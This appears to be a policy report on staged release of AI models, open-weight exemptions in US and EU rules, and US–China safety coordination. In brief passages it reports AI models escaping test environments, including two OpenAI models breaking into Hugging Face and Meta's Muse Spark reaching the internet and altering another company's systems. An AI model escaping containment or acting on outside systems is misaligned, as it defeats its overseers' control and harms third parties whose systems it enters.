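### From GPT-2 to published weights

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and abuse, so it first published only a version with 124 million parameters. Two larger versions followed in May and August. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found GPT-2's text, how reliably software could detect that text, and whether extremists could use the model. OpenAI released the full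 model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution was exaggerated. In August, only six months after the restriction began, two graduate students at Brown University published their own equivalent of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI published model weights at every stage of GPT-2's release. It could not withdraw the small version, but it could learn from that release before deciding whether to publish a larger one. Developers now more often widen access to a single model in stages, which leaves them more ways to restrict access again.

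| Stage | What the developer gains | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Measurements of dangerous abilities | Shelve the model |
| Outside testers | A check on those measurements | Withhold the release |
| Selected defenders | Time for them to repair software the model could attack | Close their accounts |
| General access through an API | Knowledge of how people misuse the model in practice | Add a filter or switch the model off |
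| Published weights | Other people's research and improvements | None, for copies already made |

Anthropic moved Fable 5 back to an earlier stage in this table in June 2026, when it switched the model off three days after launch. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, people could have kept using that version, without the classifier Anthropic added later, for as long as they found it useful.

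The value of being able to switch off a faulty model depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent. Switching it off after three days prevents most of the harm it could do over six months if no equivalent appears in that time, but very little if one appears the following week.

Holding a model back for testing has its own dangers, because the developer has to keep the model contained while testing it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July.

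### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. The company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and tests. The card was Anthropic's first for a model that customers could not buy.

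Anthropic gave the members of Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls this an unusual move. WaveSpeed, which sells access to AI models, lists eleven members besides Anthropic, including Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not plan to make the preview generally available, but said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of that class safely. It released Fable 5 nine weeks later.

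All the organisations on WaveSpeed's list are American. Other countries still benefit, because people everywhere use Linux, Windows and Cisco's network equipment, and repairs reach them too. But a European software company or a foreign ministry with its own systems could not use the model to search its own code. A government that already distrusts American suppliers will notice that its defenders were not in the first group.

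By July the US government was also starting to take over the choice of early users from companies. Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI those of its similar programme, Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reproduced by ChinaTechNews, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve companies' releases.

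### How long a restriction can last

Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in mid-2026, by AISI's measurements. Applied to Mythos Preview, that gives:

7 April 2026 + 4 months = 7 August 2026

7 April 2026 + 7 months = 7 November 2026

So an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would be expected between those dates. CAISI's eight-month estimate, which is for general capability, would put it in early December.

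Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, 11 days before the period began. In joint British and American tests, it completed over 11 fewer steps of a simulated network attack than the best American models. It completed six more steps than GLM-5.2 had a month earlier, and two more gains of that size would have closed the gap, though the later steps may well be harder. The result fits the estimate but supports it only weakly, since nobody would have expected Kimi K3 to match the American models by July.

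Later releases are harder to judge. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, two days before the end of the period. On the Artificial Analysis index of late October, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best closed model and GLM-5.3 was 26 behind. The index measures general ability, and a model can do well on it without being able to carry out a long attack. Given its score, GLM-5.3 is unlikely to match Mythos Preview. Only the attack tests that AISI ran on Kimi K3 could show whether K3.1 Pro does.

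Other models may also take longer than average to match Mythos Preview. AISI counted it among the largest jumps it had measured, while the average lag is based mostly on smaller improvements. But other models can match some of a restricted model's capabilities almost immediately. In June, Kimi K2.7 could already find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report that led to the order against Fable 5. A restriction therefore becomes less effective over time, starting with the easier attacks.

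Defenders therefore have months to prepare, but some need longer. A cloud company can repair its own servers in days, but a hospital may depend on a supplier to update a scanner, and some equipment never gets an update.

### The American testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), turns staged release into an official procedure:

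1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

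The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It directed the government's cybersecurity agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. It does not mention open weights.

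The length of the review was disputed. A draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The review uses up part of the developer's lead if rivals keep working during it. With a lead of four to seven months, 30 days of government testing leaves the trusted partners three to six months to repair software before an open-weight equivalent is likely. Ninety days would have left them one to four months. But a delay may also slow rivals, because they can't distil a model that nobody outside the government can use.

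Some government testing was already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May the Commerce Department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that hackers could target the sensitive model details the government collects.

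Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials asked for models as close as possible to the version the public would get. Testing this version makes sense for checking safeguards, but the government learns about dangerous abilities late.

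The framework leaves out open models, and under one clause nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Mitchell reported the next day that officials had told companies that open models might be added later. A week later, *WIRED* reported that the change was almost certain. According to ifeng's summary of that report, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), an open model would face testing once it reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models or GPT-5.6. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covered among the things outsiders did not know.

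Whether the framework is really voluntary is also disputed. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the same author argues that after the June order against Anthropic no company will feel free to refuse. He also worries that secret rules could allow favouritism, with an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other's. The centre is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, but its concern about secret criteria is also common on the right. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from both sides asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

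Stan adds that smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings. NVIDIA, a large developer of open-weight models, did take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Foreign governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners. An allied state could therefore still be waiting for general release while American banks and utilities were already using the model to repair their systems.

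### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

Evidence supports only some of the explanations for the exemption. The White House gave no reason at the time, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

The administration has said it wants to promote American open models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 2025 AI Action Plan called for American leadership in "open models founded on American values". Tech Brew quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted the whole planet to prefer it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the framework as an attempt to manage security risks without rules so heavy that the United States loses the technology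 race to Beijing.

People who wanted American open models to succeed could reasonably support or oppose an exemption, though. According to ifeng's summary of the *WIRED* report, some officials feared that an exemption would hurt open models, because businesses might hesitate to use a model without the government approval its closed rivals had. They also recognised that up to 30 days of testing could slow development. By mid-August the administration seemed to be changing its mind.

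NVIDIA's influence is harder to establish. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent in the week before officials presented the framework. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University writes in Tech Policy Press that the exclusion "seems to have stemmed in part" from a campaign by NVIDIA and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The timing is consistent with his account, but the companies were campaigning mainly against restrictions on Chinese models, and nobody has published evidence that the meetings changed the framework's text.

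There is some evidence against a deliberate strategy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, points out that the White House's national security technology strategy, also from August, does not mention open weights anywhere in its 24 pages. This is weak evidence because the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete, but one might expect an administration with a settled plan to win through open models to mention them. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American ones, so officials may instead have thought that there was nothing to test.

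In the American debate, sovereignty mainly means independence from a vendor. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption on the grounds that federal agencies can adapt open models without relying on one company's policies, finances or continued cooperation. European and Asian governments make a similar argument about American companies. The article is an outside commentator's defence and does not show what the officials were thinking.

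Tech Brew also suggests a technical reason. Anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so a safety review of an open model would be "pretty toothless". That criticism is fair for a review that tests only refusals, but the executive order calls for tests of hacking ability, which remains after the refusals are removed. Testers could remove the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then measure that ability. The result would matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because there is no chance to act on it after release.

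Extending the framework would still not cover the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), because it relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption might help Chinese open-source companies. The exemption's immediate effect on safety was probably small, since American open-weight models were behind both Chinese open-weight models and closed models. The effect would grow if the administration succeeded in promoting American open models.

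### Duties and exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act also exempts open models from some of its requirements. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but developers of open-source models are exempt from both. Open-source developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

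The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must still evaluate the model if it publishes the weights, although protecting them against theft then matters little.

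Publishing weights is not enough to qualify for the relief either. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or require large users to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires such an agreement from big hosting businesses, so it would probably not qualify, whatever the model's training compute. Apertus, released under Apache 2.0, is much more likely to qualify.

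| | American framework, according to press reports | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Open-weight models | Left out at first | Included |
| Main tester | Government agencies, with classified tests | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation |
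| Risks | Mainly hacking | All systemic risks |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |

The Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That includes Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of computing power. A recall would work on a closed model much as the American order worked on Fable 5. For an open-weight model, it would affect only download sites and commercial hosts in Europe.

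The main proposal to amend the Act, the Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025, mostly sought to postpone rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. It proposed no change to the open-source relief or the 10²⁵ presumption, so the start of enforcement was the bigger change for open-weight developers in 2026.

The EU's legislative record shows more about motives than the American one. The AI Act's preamble justifies lighter rules for open-source models by their contribution to research, innovation and economic growth. In June 2023, the European Parliament called for duties on developers of large models, whether or not the models were open-source. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper against binding rules for large models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly so that European companies could compete. The final deal in December included binding rules,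 with lighter ones for open-source models below the systemic-risk level.

France was protecting Mistral, which published its models' weights and lobbied against strict rules. The three governments are on record as wanting to help European companies. The claim that Mistral's lobbying produced this exemption is inferred from the order of events, because the final negotiations were private and many open-source groups had asked for similar relief. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral launched a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had talked a great deal about European independence while negotiating with an American company.

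The compromise has suited European sovereignty projects so far. Every state-backed model whose training compute is known falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so its developers can use the open-source relief if the licence qualifies. A state programme that passed the threshold in 2027 would have to test its model as a private company does. The testing would cost money, but the requirement wouldn't stop the programme from publishing the weights.

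### What open-weight developers test before release

A developer can have good reasons to test a model even where no government requires it. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark after its own safety review and offered the model as a closed service instead. The review covered hacking, loss of control, and chemical and biological risks.

The review's "high risk" result in chemistry and biology was for the model without added safeguards. A company can judge the risk of a closed service with its filters and monitoring in place, but the result without safeguards is a better guide for published weights, because users can remove most of the safeguards. A model can therefore be acceptable behind an API but not as a download, as Meta seems to have concluded. Keeping the weights private also helps Meta earn money from the model, so safety may not have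 been its only reason.

The decision may not hold for long. MacCarthy reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. During a cybersecurity test of the closed version 1.1, an outside testing company misconfigured the environment, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after customers began using the model. MacCarthy is right that it makes little sense for the August framework to let the government ask to test a closed version but not the one anyone could download.

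He goes further and wants the government to ban open models that fail their tests. He answers the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards by saying that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's too. That understates the difference, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a suspicious job and close the account. His case is better without this reply, because a test of what a model can do with its refusals removed is still valid if users remove them.

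OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss and published the results, which is still unusual. The Swiss team manually tested Apertus for dangerous knowledge before releasing it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its API for 11 days before publishing the weights. That was long enough for outsiders to notice obvious faults, but only about a third of the time the American framework allows for a closed model. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

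Outside tests of open-weight models often come too late to affect the release. CAISI's detailed evaluation of GLM-5.2 used files that Z.ai had already posted publicly. The results were useful to a ministry considering whether to adopt the model, but they could not inform Z.ai's decision to publish it.

The Washington Examiner article defends the exemption but proposes several helpful measures. The government could publish the kinds of ability that concern it without revealing its classified tests. Developers could publish evaluations that others can repeat, along with a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A ministry could use the hash to check that it had downloaded the same weights the developer tested, but it would have to repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model. High-risk uses would get separate tests of the complete system, including the model's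 tools and permissions. None of these proposals would oblige a developer to wait for test results before uploading the weights.

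## International safety coordination when states want their own models

Testing a model before release helps only if the developer acts on a bad result, and acting on it helps much less if competitors with similar models don't do the same. Governments face the same problem, and many of them want someone to publish model weights.

### Why restraint is a collective problem

Most of the benefits of publishing a powerful model go to the publisher and to people who wanted a copy. Moonshot gains customers, the Chinese government gains influence abroad, and a ministry in Jakarta gets a model that nobody can switch off. If the weights also help a gang attack hospitals, those hospitals could be in any country. The publisher suffers little of that harm and so has little reason to take it into account.

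Pollution is a similar problem, but partial restraint does more to reduce it. A river gets much cleaner if nine out of ten factories stop polluting it. If nine out of ten developers keep their weights private and the tenth publishes an equally capable model, everyone can download it. The nine have given up customers and influence in return for a delay, and a developer that expects this has a reason to publish first.

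Good intentions would not prevent this. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects all the others. Every member cares only about the common good, but they judge the action differently. If they all follow their own judgement, the action will happen more often than is best for the group, because only one member has to underestimate the harm. Schubert (2022) gives examples including leaks about weapons technology, a country trying to cool the climate on its own, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Introducing the rabbits is perhaps the closest comparison to publishing weights, since nobody has been able to reverse it.

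### Twenty developers and a 5% error

Suppose that 20 developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each one tests its model and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even a group of careful, well-meaning developers would probably release a dangerous model. For the group's risk to fall to 5%, each developer could be wrong in only about 0.26% of its decisions, or roughly 1 in 390.

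The table gives the chance of at least one mistaken release for other numbers of developers and other error rates.

| Developers | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 2.5% of the time | Each wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 18% |

If the number of developers doubles but each makes half as many mistakes, the risk stays about the same. A successful national programme adds another developer, but it may also make its government better at testing.

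Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members from acting against the judgement of the group. Schubert lists ways to put this into practice, such as voting, discussing the action beforehand, or habitually deferring to the others. If the 20 developers voted and published only when at least 11 were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about one in two billion. That estimate is far too optimistic because it assumes the developers make mistakes independently, but it shows how much of the 64% comes from letting the least cautious developer decide for everyone. Requiring all 20 to agree would cause the opposite problem. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the group would block 64% of safe models.

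### What the calculation leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that developers' mistakes are independent. Developers use many of the same tests and training methods, so if one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5%. Real developers are somewhere between these extremes, and the 5% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

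The United States and China could now settle between them most of the question of whether to restrict open-weight models near the frontier, because Chinese companies publish nearly all of these models and the Chinese government could stop them. Twenty governments would therefore be too many for a negotiation for now. A settlement between the two countries would become harder if the national programmes in Japan, India, Germany, South Korea and Canada succeeded, because each of those governments would then have to decide whether to allow the release of its own country's models.

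Developers can also learn from each other's decisions. If 19 of them have tested similar models and kept the weights private, the twentieth should doubt its own favourable result. But this only works if the others explain their decisions, because a company that withholds its weights without giving a reason may only be protecting its revenue. Meta told the public that Muse Spark had crossed its "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, which is useful to anyone with a comparable model.

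The calculation also leaves out publishers' motives and the timing of publication. For commercial or political reasons, some publishers may release a model they know to be risky, which makes the problem worse than the calculation suggests. Delays make it less severe, because if most developers hold back and the last one publishes three months later, defenders have that time to repair their software.

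Finally, the calculation assumes that publishing is a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Safety researchers who used DeepSeek-R1 might sympathise, because a cautious majority could well have voted against releasing it. The objection is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the harm from one such release could outweigh the benefits of many useful ones.

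### What governments have said about openness

Governments have endorsed open AI in several international texts since 2025. None of these texts requires a state to publish a model or to stop anyone from publishing one.

The February 2025 Paris summit declaration made it a priority for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but gave no guidance for cases where openness and safety conflict. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a voluntary declaration that the United States endorsed, although it had refused to sign the Paris one. The participants recognised that open-source AI can help countries adapt and spread useful systems, and they supported cooperation that respects national sovereignty. They did not agree on what would make a model too dangerous to publish.

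China's president, Xi Jinping, made openness the first of four principles in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second principle was safety, for which he wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same paragraph, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He never used the word "sovereignty", but this objection is a similar complaint about countries that restrict technology on security grounds.

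The firm promises in the speech were about aid. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Xi did not promise to keep publishing weights or to test models before publishing them.

Specialists on Chinese technology policy discussed how to interpret this in DigiChina's *Forum*. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought Xi was not ready to give up open source, partly because its popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. But she could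 not tell whether the restrictions then under discussion came from that worry or from a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home. China's October draft catalogue would grant open-source releases automatic licences, which suggests that Beijing has so far put openness first.

Chinese companies may have taken the speech as encouragement. Alibaba had kept its best models closed since late 2025. Within days of the speech, it previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and promised to publish the weights (Ferrari, 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). Competition is at least as likely an explanation, because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 only three days before Alibaba's preview.

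### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Brazil and Serbia. The ministry describes WAICO as an independent organisation that will promote AI's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The United States is not a member.

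The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet states, lists three main functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). They are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. The document mentions safety among WAICO's objectives, but none of the three functions involves testing models or deciding which ones are safe to publish.

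When China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, officials emphasised respect for national sovereignty and said that each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports. A body founded on that principle will find it hard to tell members which models they may not release. It could still improve safety by giving poorer members testing tools and training people to use them.

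Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, thinks China's offer of open models appeals to developing countries because it promises control over their own digital infrastructure, but questions how much autonomy they will gain if the models come with Chinese standards and hardware. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though Beijing often calls for respect for other cultures. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations have not been very successful, and is waiting to see whether a broader range of countries joins this one.

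### The Chengdu Statement

The United States and China both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers encouraged members to back open-source projects and models, provided that these have "strong security assurance through development and deployment". Such a condition is unusual among these texts. The ministers also wanted members to respect security, data protection and intellectual property.

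"Encourage" creates no obligation, and the ministers did not define strong security assurance. The term could mean protecting the code against tampering, which open-source programmers already do, or testing whether a model can help with an attack. The words "through development and deployment" are also hard to apply to published weights, because a developer can give assurances about how it built the model, but anyone can deploy it, with or without safeguards.

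Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 four days later. The statement did not require the company to show that it had met the condition, or China to ask. Still, APEC members could build on the wording if they ever want to agree on tests. A separate APEC forum on AI adopted the same sentence the following day (APEC, 2026), so the wording was probably deliberate.

### Efforts to coordinate on safety

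Governments have also started several international efforts to understand or reduce the risks from AI. Most of these efforts deal with open release indirectly or not at all.

| Effort | Main subject | Treatment of open release |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Analyses the risks and benefits but sets no rule |
| Network of national AI institutes | Methods for testing models | Has tested open-weight models but does not decide on releases |
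| US–China dialogue | AI risks, testing and human control | A reported possible topic in May 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | No announced provision |
| Manchester Compact, a British proposal | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Not one of the announced themes |

The International AI Safety Report covers open weights in the most depth. Bengio and colleagues weigh the benefits for researchers and countries with few resources against the loss of developers' ability to recall a model, maintain its safeguards and monitor its use. The governments that commissioned the report wanted a scientific review, not policy advice, so it does not say when a developer should withhold weights. It gives negotiators roughly the same facts to work from when they argue about what to do.

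The network of national AI institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Its early joint exercises used open-weight models, among them Meta's Llama 3.1 and versions of Mistral's and Google's models. In one exercise, the institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Open weights suit this work because every institute can run the same files on its own machines. The institutes can tell a government what a model does but have no power to stop a company from publishing it.

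A promise made by 16 developers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 comes closer to a rule on release. The developers, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), said they would not deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them, which is much the same situation that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Moonshot and DeepSeek did not join the promise.

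*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, mentions proposals to restrict models above certain capability thresholds and leave smaller ones fully open, which could serve as a compromise. Apertus, for example, would be unrestricted under such a rule. The hard part would be getting governments to agree on the threshold, who measures models against it, and what happens when a company ignores the result.

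### The US–China dialogue

Only the United States and China could currently make a rule that covers most frontier developers. In May 2026, before President Trump visited Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering talks on AI. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* reports that, according to sources, the talks could cover non-state groups misusing powerful open-source tools. Both governments have an interest in preventing this because a criminal gang could use a downloaded model to attack either country.

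On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. This made agreement easier but left out one of Beijing's main grievances, which is also one of the main reasons Chinese companies publish weights.

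Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The leaders had also agreed on the alert channel.

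On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the dialogue is the most relevant to open release. If both governments ran similar tests, they could at least agree on what a model can do. They have not announced what should happen if a model does badly.

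When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main reported result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The talks in May might have covered the same sort of misuse, but Bessent presented it as a reason to compete.

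### What an incident channel can do about open weights

An alert channel works best for closed models. When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could investigate and stop them because they ran on systems it controlled. If a similar incident threatened China, Washington could get the facts from the developer and pass them on to Beijing.

When an incident involves a downloaded model, the developer may know less about it than the victim does. Bessent wants the United States and China each to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose a gang in a third country uses a modified copy of Qwen to attack an American power company. Alibaba cannot see the gang's requests, so Beijing would have nothing to report. Beijing could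 also reasonably deny that this was a Chinese incident. A warning channel might still help the two governments establish that neither was behind the attack, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

EconoTimes found that public statements about the channel did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Earlier lines of communication have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, arguing that the two sides can set up a warning system before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share some vulnerabilities.

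In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend building on the experience of an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. This is sensible advice for an incident channel, but it is also a reason to keep the open release of model weights off the agenda. Chinese companies would lose customers and China would lose influence under a limit on publishing weights, so including the subject might endanger the rest of the talks.

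### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

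Independent checks could include testing open-weight models before publication, but the plan does not single out these models. Human control is also harder to guarantee once weights are published, because no one can oversee every copy. The G20 is a promising place to raise this, since it includes the United States, China and many of the states that adopt their models. But it usually works by consensus, so any large member can weaken the text, and Trump has already objected to common rules.

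### How sovereignty can block a common rule

At the APEC summit in November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called there for shared efforts against security risks, but he has also opposed using national security to justify restrictions. Both leaders have thus left themselves room to reject a rule on model release, Trump to preserve American leadership and Xi to preserve other countries' access to Chinese technology.

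States that adopt open-weight models may also resist limits on them. A government that has built its national model on Qwen or Llama needs someone to publish the next version. A ban would deny it that version but give it only part of the benefit, since the attacks prevented might have happened in other countries. If many such states acted together in WAICO or the United Nations, they could portray a limit on open weights as an attempt by rich countries to keep AI for themselves. That suspicion would have some basis, since American officials and customers regained access to Mythos 5 before most foreigners did.

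The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to it, but France and China, which were building their own nuclear forces, refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and fallout reached countries that had no say. The treaty was still worth having, because each test the other powers gave up meant less fallout. Holdouts would weaken an agreement on model weights more, since a single publisher can supply the whole world.

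### How national capacity can help

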